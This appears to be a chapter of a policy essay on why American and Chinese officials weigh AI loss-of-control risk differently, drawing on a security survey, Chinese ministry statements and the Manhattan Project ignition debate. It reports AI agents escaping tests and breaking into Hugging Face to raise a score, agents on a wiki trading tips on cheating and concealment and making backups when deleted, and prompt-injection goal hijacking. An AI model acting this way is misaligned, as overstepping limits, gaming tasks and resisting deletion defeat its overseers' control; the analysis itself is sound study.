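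The sample was unusually focused on AI, even for Washington. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people, so officials with little connection to AI were unlikely to be asked. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Over half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably overrepresented people who consider AI an important issue.

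The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, paid for the survey. In October 2025 the non-profit published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely, so it has an interest in alarming results. The institute that ran the survey says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind. The many unalarming answers about extinction are also some evidence that the survey didn't collect only the opinions its funder wanted. But the funding may have influenced the choice of questions, and the press release leads with the 61% figure without mentioning that it excludes half the sample.

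The format creates smaller problems. Every respondent saw the options in the same order, which can favour the first one. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have given the answer that sounded most responsible.

The survey's timing could have pushed the results in either direction. People answered soon after Mythos Preview had made AI hacking widely discussed in Washington, which may have helped put misuse at the top of the ranking, but before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked real companies. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release that these incidents would surely have influenced the results. She is probably right, and the most likely effect is more worry about loss of control. But many officials could also have concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face that the country needed better cyber defences.

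Together, these weaknesses mean that the 33% can't be treated as the opinion of "the Pentagon" or of American security officials in general. The survey can support the narrower claim that many experienced people who work on both AI and national security think AI could escape human control within ten years. Even a sample chosen this way would have shown it if none of them had heard of the idea or all of them thought it silly.

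### Why policy can discount a risk that practitioners see

In their foreword to the survey, Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go on. Compton could act on his own estimate, but hardly any of the survey's respondents can do the same with AI. Some have retired or left government. Those still serving answer to superiors who may see the risk differently, and the president, who called concern about AI a hoax, can overrule them.

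The survey respondents' priorities overlap with Trump's more than the survey's headline suggests. Most put misuse among the top threats, and Trump's June executive order is about misuse. Asked to name the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response. Many blamed slow purchasing and timid officials for holding back military AI, the same complaint Hegseth had made in January. Officials can believe that AI may escape human control and still work to get it to soldiers faster.

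Seeing the risk also doesn't necessarily make someone want to slow down. Asked to choose between the speed of AI development and safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% gave strong priority to safety. Some of those who preferred speed may have shared Vance's fear of pausing while China continued. They could also have heard a similar argument from Anthropic, a company known for its warnings. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said at a forum in September that the United States had to stay in the lead because "You cannot do safety from second place", the Los Angeles Times reports.

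Even a worried official may have nowhere to send a warning. Respondents said the government had no process for deciding how to respond to signs that AI was escaping control, and no agreed threshold at which somebody would have to act. They also thought the government couldn't test advanced models properly without relying on the companies that sell them. An analyst who concluded that a new model was misaligned could write a memo, but no rule would require anyone to delay the model, so the analyst's conclusion might have no visible effect on American policy.

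The practitioners and the administration do seem to want different kinds of AI. Only 10% of survey respondents thought the country should first develop systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose. Most of the others preferred less autonomous or more specialized systems. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, and some respondents who preferred other kinds of AI may now have to help set it up.

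## What Chinese leaders and security officials believe

In 2024, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI with a Chinese delegation in Geneva, but the delegation treated it as almost theoretical. Two years later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments had to prevent loss of control, and Chinese agencies warned the public about AI agents that had escaped their American developers. But the minister who runs China's main intelligence service then listed six dangers of AI, and loss of control was not among them.

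### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks grew out of a 2023 meeting near San Francisco between Xi and President Biden, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to U.S. export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

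The delegates must have known about misalignment risk, because the Americans had described it to them. Calling it theoretical suggests that they discounted it, but they also had a reason to understate any worry. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A delegate who expects a trap won't want to admit that the capability is dangerous, even if he thinks it is.

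China accepted one limit on AI in 2024. That November, in Peru, China and the United States agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But the agreement didn't require either country to slow AI development, and someone who feared only ordinary computer errors would have had good reason to support it.

The two former officials the newspaper quotes by name about China's attitude, Sullivan and Daniel Remler, both worked for Biden. A Chinese participant might remember Geneva differently, perhaps as a meeting where the Americans wanted to discuss a hypothetical danger while they were damaging China's chip supply.

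### Whether China wants AGI

Sullivan also had a simpler explanation for what happened in Geneva. He thinks Chinese officials were, and still are, less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will transform everything. Misalignment and loss of control therefore seemed to them "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how they expected AI to spread through China.

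In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, to prioritise "application-oriented development" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" and are concentrating on using AI in manufacturing, robots and the rest of the economy. Factory managers who use AI for tasks such as finding cracks in metal castings have little reason to worry that it will try to seize power.

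If Sullivan is right, the officials in Geneva discounted the risk for a partly sound reason. China has less to make safe if nobody there is building AI that might escape control. But a misaligned American superintelligence would endanger people in China too, so not wanting to build AGI doesn't explain a lack of interest in what American laboratories might build.

Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claim. He says China fell behind because it couldn't keep up, not because it chose a different goal. According to him, Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and Claude Mythos Preview impressed many of them "to the point of despair". The heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained they lack computing power, and some have said they may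 never catch up.

People who didn't want such a model would have no reason to despair at it. A shortage of money also helps explain why China might be doing less than it would like. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion, compared with nearly $800 billion for OpenAI. In a memo that spring, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to reproduce American models by training on their output, and of deliberately removing the safety protocols. It didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

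All of this is evidence of ambition, mostly among engineers and companies. It supports Remler's doubt that China is uninterested in AGI better than his doubt that China is ignorant of its risks, because the head of a laboratory can want AGI badly without worrying about misalignment. Sheehan adds that Americans in the field find it hard to believe that China isn't focused on AGI, and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper reports that most insiders think Beijing's instructions to its companies show what it really wants.

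### "Loss of control" in official documents

The Chinese government was writing about control of AI even as its diplomats called runaway AI theoretical. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published seven months before the Geneva talks, warned of unpredictable risks and, in its Chinese text, called for AI technology to become steadily more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. But "controllable" could mean that an AI obeys its operator or that the industry obeys its regulator. The initiative also objects to using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, which is misuse rather than misalignment.

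China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more explicit. Its first edition, from September 2024, listed the possibility that an AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The 2025 edition kept the warning about self-aware AI. The framework, which was drafted by experts, therefore warned of the most extreme form of misalignment in the same year that the delegates in Geneva called the danger academic.

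The mention of self-awareness may have made the danger easier to dismiss. A system can pursue the wrong aim without being self-aware, as the robotic arm did when it only appeared to grasp things. An official who thinks loss of control begins when a machine becomes self-aware may reasonably conclude that it is a long way off, and so discount a risk that could come from much more ordinary systems.

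Senior officials also talked about keeping AI under control without saying what they feared. China Daily (2025) reports that at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, officials responsible for law and the internet called for legal "red lines and high lines" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, said that AI "cannot deviate from the direction of human civilizational progress", which could be said of almost any technology.

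Xi was more specific the following summer. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026). The Chinese word is *shikong*, for which researchers at Tsinghua had found no established definition in AI, so the phrase alone doesn't show that he meant misalignment. But he also asked governments both to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control", which makes that reading more likely. People who misuse an AI usually have it under control, so he would have had little reason to add the second request if he were thinking only of misuse.

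Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. The Chinese word for "inherent", *neisheng*, means "arising from within", which suggests that he or his speechwriters meant dangers that come from the technology itself. These could include misalignment, but also ordinary errors and bias. He spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so he wasn't responding to that disclosure.

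Xi didn't say how likely loss of control was or what would prevent it, and he didn't suggest slowing down. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Immediately after asking for human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing describes measures such as American chip controls. Xi raised both issues, whereas the Chinese delegates in Geneva had changed the subject from runaway AI to export controls.

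Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua explained this part of the speech in *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Security and Controllability* (2026). The article warned that AI could go out of control and damage human well-being, but its examples of what happens when people ignore AI's risks were algorithmic bias, information bubbles and the abuse of personal data. It added that making AI trustworthy didn't mean putting it in shackles. A local official who relied on the article to understand the speech wouldn't learn that an AI might pursue an aim nobody gave it.

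### How Chinese agencies described the runaway agents

On 5 August the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, discussed the break-in at Hugging Face in a social media post, *Beware of AI "Acting on Its Own"* (2026). It said that an OpenAI model had "lost control and escaped" from an internal test, and that the model, seeking a higher score, had exploited an unknown software flaw and worked out that Hugging Face probably held data related to the test. The ministry emphasised that no human had told the model to do this, and warned that an AI may get round safety rules to finish its task.

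This is a good description of misalignment, though the ministry didn't use the word. Its explanation of why the danger was hard to manage is less convincing. It blamed "closed-source" models, whose developers keep the inner workings private, and pointed out that investigators had to use a Chinese open-source model to trace the attack because the main American models couldn't process the malicious code. Openness lets more people examine a model, but even complete access may not reveal what it has learned, as the coin experiment showed.

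The ministry's advice would not have prevented the break-in either. The ministry told people to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, to keep identity numbers and state secrets out of chatbots, to give AI tools as few permissions as possible, and not to spread rumours. Although it had publicly recognised a misaligned AI, these measures mostly protect against spies, fraudsters and propagandists. The advice was sensible for the ordinary users it was meant for, and the ministry may have told Chinese laboratories something different in private.

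The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, went further on 1 September. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of one of its bureaus, told a press conference that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and required great vigilance, according to Jiemian's Chinese news report *AI Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026). Wang described agents that had got out of their test environments, avoided safety limits and attacked real systems.

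The regulator lists the escaped agents separately from misuse. Another item on its list is that attackers could take over agents such as OpenClaw, a popular tool with broad access to a user's computer, and use them to spy or break into networks. A third is people using AI to spread illegal content or do unethical biological research. Wang therefore recognised that an AI might cause harm by itself as well as on somebody's orders, though the report gives no explanation from Wang of what the escaped agents were trying to achieve. This is the clearest public sign that part of the Chinese government perceives misalignment risk, but it came from a mid-ranking official at an agency that regulates AI and doesn't decide how hard China races.

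Wang also accused an unnamed country of inventing test results to discredit other countries' models. An agency that believes this will be slow to accept foreign evidence that a Chinese model is misaligned, even if it agrees misalignment is possible.

Both agencies' examples of AI escaping control were American, while Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, blamed Chinese models. Each government can see the danger in its rival's AI more easily than in its own, and this can make a race worse than if it underestimated the risk from all AI equally. In the earlier example from the extended race model, the leader's safety fell to 0.35 when the follower saw 80% of the risk in every project. If the follower instead sees all of the risk in the leader's project but still only 80% in its own, the leader's safety falls to 0.30, the lowest possible in that example, because the follower is more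 afraid of the leader winning but no more afraid of winning carelessly itself.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. A New York Times report, which Infobae carried in Spanish, called it the most detailed and senior account yet of how Beijing sees the technology's security risks. JRJ's *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reproduces his list:

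1. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make hacking cheaper and more automatic, and put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets and personal data, while careless Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
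4. Countries with an advantage in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts the way China governs society, because algorithms are opaque, data can be poisoned or abused, and laws lag behind.
6. AI is changing war, and whoever has the better algorithms for finding and hitting targets will take the initiative on the battlefield.

Chen doesn't list uncontrolled AI as a risk. In the first three risks, the harm comes from propagandists, hackers, spies and careless users, and in the fourth and sixth it comes from rival governments and armies. Under the second, he writes that cyber conflict has reached a stage of "AI against AI", but he attributes this ability to "some countries and organisations", so people are still directing the attacks. Under the third, his concern about agents like OpenClaw is that outsiders could operate them remotely.

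The fifth risk comes closest to misalignment, since it covers opaque algorithms, which might hide a wrong aim, and systems that make decisions automatically. But Chen's concerns are that opacity could amplify existing social bias and that automatic decisions make it hard to determine who is responsible. He doesn't say that such a system might work against the people operating it, which a minister who feared misalignment could easily have added. The word *shikong* doesn't appear in the description of any of the six risks.

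*China's Intelligence Chief Warns*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' version of an AFP report, also notes that Chen didn't address existential risks or the need to slow AI down. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) finds that he saw AI's dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The New York Times report contrasts his concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

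The Los Angeles Times presented the article differently, as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten the Party's control. An American official told the newspaper that Chen's blunt assessment reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. If the official meant misalignment, Chen's colleagues were more worried about it than his six risks suggest. But the official may have meant the risks that Chen listed, and a government can fear that a deepfake of Xi will cause a panic without worrying about misaligned AI.

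Chen might also have believed in the danger and chosen not to mention it, but that is hard to reconcile with his own ministry telling the public about an escaped AI five weeks earlier. A more ordinary possible explanation is that he or his staff drafted the list before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, since its latest figures are from June 2026. They still had several weeks to add a sentence.

His remedies had a similar focus. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that he put the Party's leadership first, including its control of the internet and data. He also wanted better coordination between departments and a platform to monitor AI risks. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reports that he asked for research into the direction of AI development and the potential risks of new technologies, along with regular guidance for companies and government departments. These measures could help with a runaway AI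 agent if the people running them were looking for one.

Chen also called for more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI, and for faster construction of computing networks and data pools. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", where China must keep the initiative. He treats falling behind as a danger in itself, and progress as part of the defence. If the threats are the ones he lists (foreign hackers, chip controls and smarter enemy weapons), better Chinese AI might indeed make China safer.

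The minister probably knew about misalignment risk and discounted it, considering it less important than the threats he listed. His article alone would also fit someone who was alarmed about AI but unaware of that risk, but his ministry had described a case of misalignment in detail.

The ministry returned to the subject on 17 September. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* summarises the ministry's account of how OpenAI agents turned a German programmers' wiki into a message board between May and June. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, including tips on cheating at tasks and hiding what they had done. When the site's administrators began deleting pages, some agents warned the rest and others made backups. The ministry concluded that AI's safety boundaries had already been breached.

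This time its advice suited the problem. It said people should immediately stop an agent that acts without authorisation and keep the records. It also criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the incident promptly, since similar activity had appeared on another platform within months. These are precautions against a misaligned agent already in use, and they don't require a developer to spend longer finding out whether the next model will behave the same way.

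### The charge of fearmongering

In the same week, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said this would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times presents the remarks as a defensive response to the American debate about AI safety, which makes it sound as if Beijing thought the danger of AI was imaginary.

The New York Times report in Infobae suggests a different meaning. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, was asked on 14 September whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. He answered that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. This looks like the same remark in another translation, and if so, he was objecting to fear of China.

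When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace two days earlier, he also said that democracies should stay ahead of China and supported restrictions on selling it powerful chips. Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, called his hope of containing China's development an unrealistic delusion. Chen didn't mention the calls to slow down.

Beijing had reason to reject this proposal even if it fully believed in the danger of misalignment. The proposal would have tightened the restrictions on China that Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva, and would have kept China in second place. The refusal is therefore little evidence of whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both sides and that each could verify.

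Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. He read Chen's article as a warning that China would never trade its political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the Communist Party wouldn't like an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see this as an international problem that required negotiation, especially while it believed it was behind. On this view, Chinese leaders could become much more worried about misalignment and respond by tightening control at home.

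### Domestic rules and the armed forces

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, which might suggest that it takes loss of control more seriously. Xinhua lists a Cybersecurity Law amended to cover AI, regulations on deepfakes and generative AI, and standards for AI ethics. The Los Angeles Times reports that China already has a process governing the release of its most advanced models, similar to the loose American framework.

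But a government can regulate AI strictly because it worries about deepfakes and political rumours rather than misalignment. A review of whether a chatbot will say something forbidden may delay its release by months without testing whether it would deceive its operators. Still, these rules show that Beijing is willing to impose delays and expense on AI companies for the sake of security, which suggests that it could require precautions against misalignment if China's leaders thought them necessary.

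The newest guidance comes closer to addressing misalignment. On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator and other departments issued opinions on AI agents, which set out safety requirements and different levels of oversight for different uses. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the opinions are a policy document and divide the risks of agents into those inherent in the technology, those from suppliers and those that arise in use.

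The analysis then lists threats that companies should guard against, drawing on an international catalogue of agent security risks. The first is "goal hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that a company's agent abandons its task and sends customer data to a stranger. The agent pursues an aim its operator never intended, but only because the attacker gave it that aim. A company could defend well against hijacking and still have an agent that had learned the wrong goal in training. Other precautions, such as limiting an agent's permissions and recording what it does, would help in both cases.

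Much less is known about what commanders in the People's Liberation Army think. The 2023 initiative called on all countries, especially major powers, to be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI. The Peru agreement on nuclear weapons also suggests that Chinese leaders don't want to hand every decision to machines. Both could reflect a fear of errors, accidental escalation or enemy interference.

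Chen's sixth risk, by contrast, gives an army strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. He writes that AI has gone from a supporting role in war to a key one, citing its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will have the advantage on the battlefield. He is a security minister rather than a general, and he doesn't discuss what would happen if the algorithms chose the wrong targets. Pete Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon also gives strong reasons for rapid adoption, but Hegseth mentioned imperfect alignment before deciding that slowness was worse.

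### After the first Chinese incident

Until October 2026 Chinese officials could treat runaway agents as an American problem. On 14 October a group of AI safety researchers called Swarmchasers reported that agents apparently running on the cloud service of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had escaped their test environment. Between 28 September and 8 October the agents tried 2,818 times to get data from a mapping service owned by Alibaba, another Chinese company. The data sought was mostly the locations of commonly used entrances to parks, museums and zoos, and most of the attempts failed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Chinese AI Agents Said to Have "Lost Control" for First Time*.

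Tencent confirmed two days later that models on its platform had browsed the web in unexpected ways. It said the models came from third parties, not its own AI team, and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to tighten network access and monitor agents more closely. That week ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a new department to study safety problems that arise as models develop, and planned to recruit ten researchers worldwide.

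On the day Tencent responded, Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, to review progress on spreading AI through the economy. Ministers described AI as a key variable for the country's future and agreed to strengthen risk assessment and "hold the bottom line" on AI safety. The newspaper doesn't report that they discussed Tencent's agents. An order to pause development, or a public inquiry into what the agents had been pursuing, would have been much stronger evidence of concern, though a few thousand failed attempts to find zoo entrances may not have seemed to justify either.

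Awareness of the danger has spread since Geneva. In 2024 the danger appeared plainly in an expert framework but was absent from the negotiations. By late 2026 the president had mentioned loss of control, the internet regulator had warned of an extreme form of it, and the security ministry had twice described how it happens. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that China was growing more concerned about losing control of AI, was following the American incidents very closely, and was mentioning the issue more often in speeches and documents.

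Most of the Chinese state still looks more like a racer that discounts misalignment risk than one that knowingly accepts it. The regulator comes closest to treating misalignment as a serious danger, while the security ministry recognises it but ranks other threats higher. Xi's position is harder to judge, because he has named the danger without saying how large he thinks it is. The diplomats' statements are mainly about rivalry with the United States, and the army's views are largely unknown. None of these officials has said publicly that China, like the racers in the 2013 model, is accepting a serious risk of disaster to keep up.

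On 1 December 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, again quoted Xi's instruction to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable. Its article *Accelerate the Building of a Secure and Controllable AI Development System* (2026) describes control as increasingly a precondition for high-quality development.

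## Why governments may judge the danger differently from labs

The heads of the leading AI companies have said for years that AI could escape human control, while most American and Chinese officials who discuss AI's dangers talk about hackers, spies and the rival country. The difference could come from how governments assess threats, what they can find out, whom they trust, or what they have already promised voters. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

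### Dangers without an enemy

A security service usually assesses a threat by asking who wants to harm the country and whether they can. A misaligned AI is hard to assess this way, because it doesn't work for an enemy state and its developers wanted it to behave. An analyst might overlook it, or worry only about an enemy who could exploit it. This would help explain why Chen Yixin traced most of the risks on his list to hostile people or governments, and why American practitioners ranked misuse above a gradual loss of human agency.

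Similarly, scholars of international relations have concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, systems that work only in specific domains, according to Rendall and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the technology itself. The first two are familiar from past arms races, but the third is new. An official who learned about arms races from this literature would know what to ask about a rival's missiles, but not about an AI system that hides its aims.

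But governments also prepare for floods, pandemics and reactor accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Even people who work on weapons can learn to fear accidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the outcome practitioners feared most from AI in nuclear command was accidental rather than hostile. Specialists in nuclear command have decades of false alarms to learn from.

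A misaligned agent can also look much like an intruder. China's Ministry of State Security, which spends much of its time catching spies, explained well why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in a speech on national threats that his staff were also considering AI systems that might evade human control. He added that AI could cause harm without ever meaning to, a distinction that a service thinking only about enemies would have missed.

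Looking for enemies therefore probably affects the priority officials give misalignment more than whether they have heard of it. Criminals already use AI to break into computers, whereas no misaligned system has yet caused a disaster, so an official who puts misuse first may be weighing the evidence sensibly. Comparing officials who track enemies with officials who plan for accidents could test whether looking for enemies lowers the priority of misalignment. If it does, the accident planners should worry more about misalignment.

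### Evidence inside the companies

Much of the best evidence about misalignment comes from training and testing the newest models. Companies own those models, employ many of the people who can interpret the results, and decide what to publish. A government that can't run the tests itself is likely to learn of a problem late and secondhand. In their foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan write that the Pentagon's early AI projects spent years trying to build independent testing and that the government still lacks it.

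This could easily explain why a minister in 2011 had never heard of misalignment, but it is a weaker explanation in 2026, when the heads of AI companies publish their fears. Many officials still can't check these warnings, so they have to decide whether to trust the people making them.

Governments can also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may learn about a failure in a foreign laboratory or an accident that a domestic company has concealed, which could make officials more worried than the companies are. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Companies and independent researchers made the main incidents of 2026 public, so there is no sign that governments knew about them first.

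### What Compton's physicists calculated and whom they told

During the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, only a few experts could judge a danger to everyone. In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together, releasing more heat until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project.

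According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which dates this visit a year later, the two men decided to keep working because Germany might build a bomb first, and to calculate the risk in the meantime. In an interview published by Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for a separate laboratory.

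A fire of this kind can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would produce energy, but hot electrons would radiate it away, and most of that radiation would escape because air is transparent to it. Where Teller and his colleagues didn't know a quantity, they assumed the value that made a disaster seem more likely, and the losses still exceeded the gains.

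Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this analysis convincing. But he notes that Teller and his colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

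The best-known number in the story is much less reliable than the physics. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives her figure as one in three million. Kent points out that the analysis contains no estimate of the risk, so neither probability could have come from it. He infers that Compton did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. Nautilus casts more doubt on the interview, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

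Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, objected to any talk of odds. He wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports. Salisbury CND (2025), a British anti-nuclear group, writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi privately put the chance of global ruin at about 10%. The foreword to the American survey describes Compton as having a number when he made his decision, but he probably did not have a meaningful one.

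Scientists made the decision, but some senior officials knew about the danger. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Fermi jokingly taking bets, hours before the test, on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, was displeased at first but later thought the joke had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the government's leading science administrators, watched the explosion and thought the flash lasted too long. In a passage quoted by Salisbury CND, he wrote that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

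There is no known record of anyone warning President Roosevelt or President Truman of this danger. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst who wrote a book about nuclear war planning, told The Real News Network that Truman never received scientists' other warnings, which were about using the bomb and the arms race that would follow.

Compton had kept a dangerous experiment from an outsider before. In 1942 Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Compton chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because he thought a lawyer shouldn't have to judge nuclear physics. Compton later wrote that Hutchins would have had to say no for the university's sake. He evidently expected Hutchins to be more cautious than the physicists.

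This complicates the idea that governments see less danger than labs because they know less. A leader who hears about a catastrophic risk and can't follow the technical argument may simply want to stop. The comparison has limits, since physicists could largely settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere using established theory, while AI researchers have no theory for determining whether a new model is misaligned. Compton's colleagues also kept their worry secret, whereas the heads of AI companies have made theirs public.

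Kent describes a later case in which experts reassured a government too easily. Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide heavy nuclei, and some people worried that the collisions might create a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen, but they also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk. One of these limits was about one in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the physicists withdrew them.

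Another group calculated an upper limit of one in 50 million on the risk. Kent points out that, multiplied by the world's population, even this would still allow an average of 120 deaths. He understood that the American government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original, flawed argument. The physicists played down the risk because they wanted the experiment to go ahead, whereas an official listening to an AI company may suspect it of exaggerating the risk.

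### Warnings from companies and rivals

When an AI company warns that its product could overpower humanity, it is also advertising how powerful the product is. If the company then asks for rules, they may be rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. An official who knows this has good reason to give the warning less weight, but not to ignore it.

A company's warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger the more often companies would issue such warnings if there were no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official initially sees a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. She believes companies would issue warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. Hearing one should raise her estimate only to about 14%. Now suppose a company also withholds a profitable model on safety grounds,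 which she thinks it would do 30% of the time if the danger were real but only 3% of the time if it weren't. Her estimate should then rise from about 14% to just over 60%.

Companies have taken some costly steps of this kind, including OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay of its next model. Some warnings also come from people with no company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. An official who still dismisses the danger as marketing needs another explanation for these cases, so suspicion of companies explains officials' doubts in 2023 better than their doubts in late 2026.

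A warning from a rival state is even harder to accept, because acting on it usually means giving something up. If Washington warns Beijing that advanced AI is too dangerous to rush and Beijing slows down, Washington gains even if the warning is false. Beijing can't easily tell an honest warning from a trick, which may be why the Chinese delegates in Geneva were so suspicious.

The physicist Werner Heisenberg may have faced the same suspicion during the Second World War. He was working on Germany's uranium research when he visited his old mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Denmark. In the interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg says Heisenberg hinted that scientists on both sides might agree not to build an atomic bomb. Bohr thought Heisenberg was trying to find out how far the Allies had got. Ellsberg admits that nobody has settled what Heisenberg wanted, and Bohr was in no better position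 to know.

The suspicion is mutual. Trump has already accused China of encouraging opposition to data centres, so he might distrust a Chinese call for restraint.

Distrust of a rival explains why a state rejects the rival's proposals better than it explains what the state believes about the danger. A government that distrusts foreign warnings can ask its own scientists. China's diplomats could have heard the same warning from Chinese experts, who had no reason to deceive them. If the diplomats still dismissed it, they must have had another reason or been hiding what they thought.

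### The cost of admitting the danger

A president who has promised to win the AI race may not want to hear that winning it quickly could be a disaster. Accepting the warning would mean slowing down companies he has praised, explaining the change to voters and perhaps letting a rival catch up. People often find reasons to believe what suits them, so he may doubt the warning and carry on. His advisers may also learn not to bring him reports he won't welcome.

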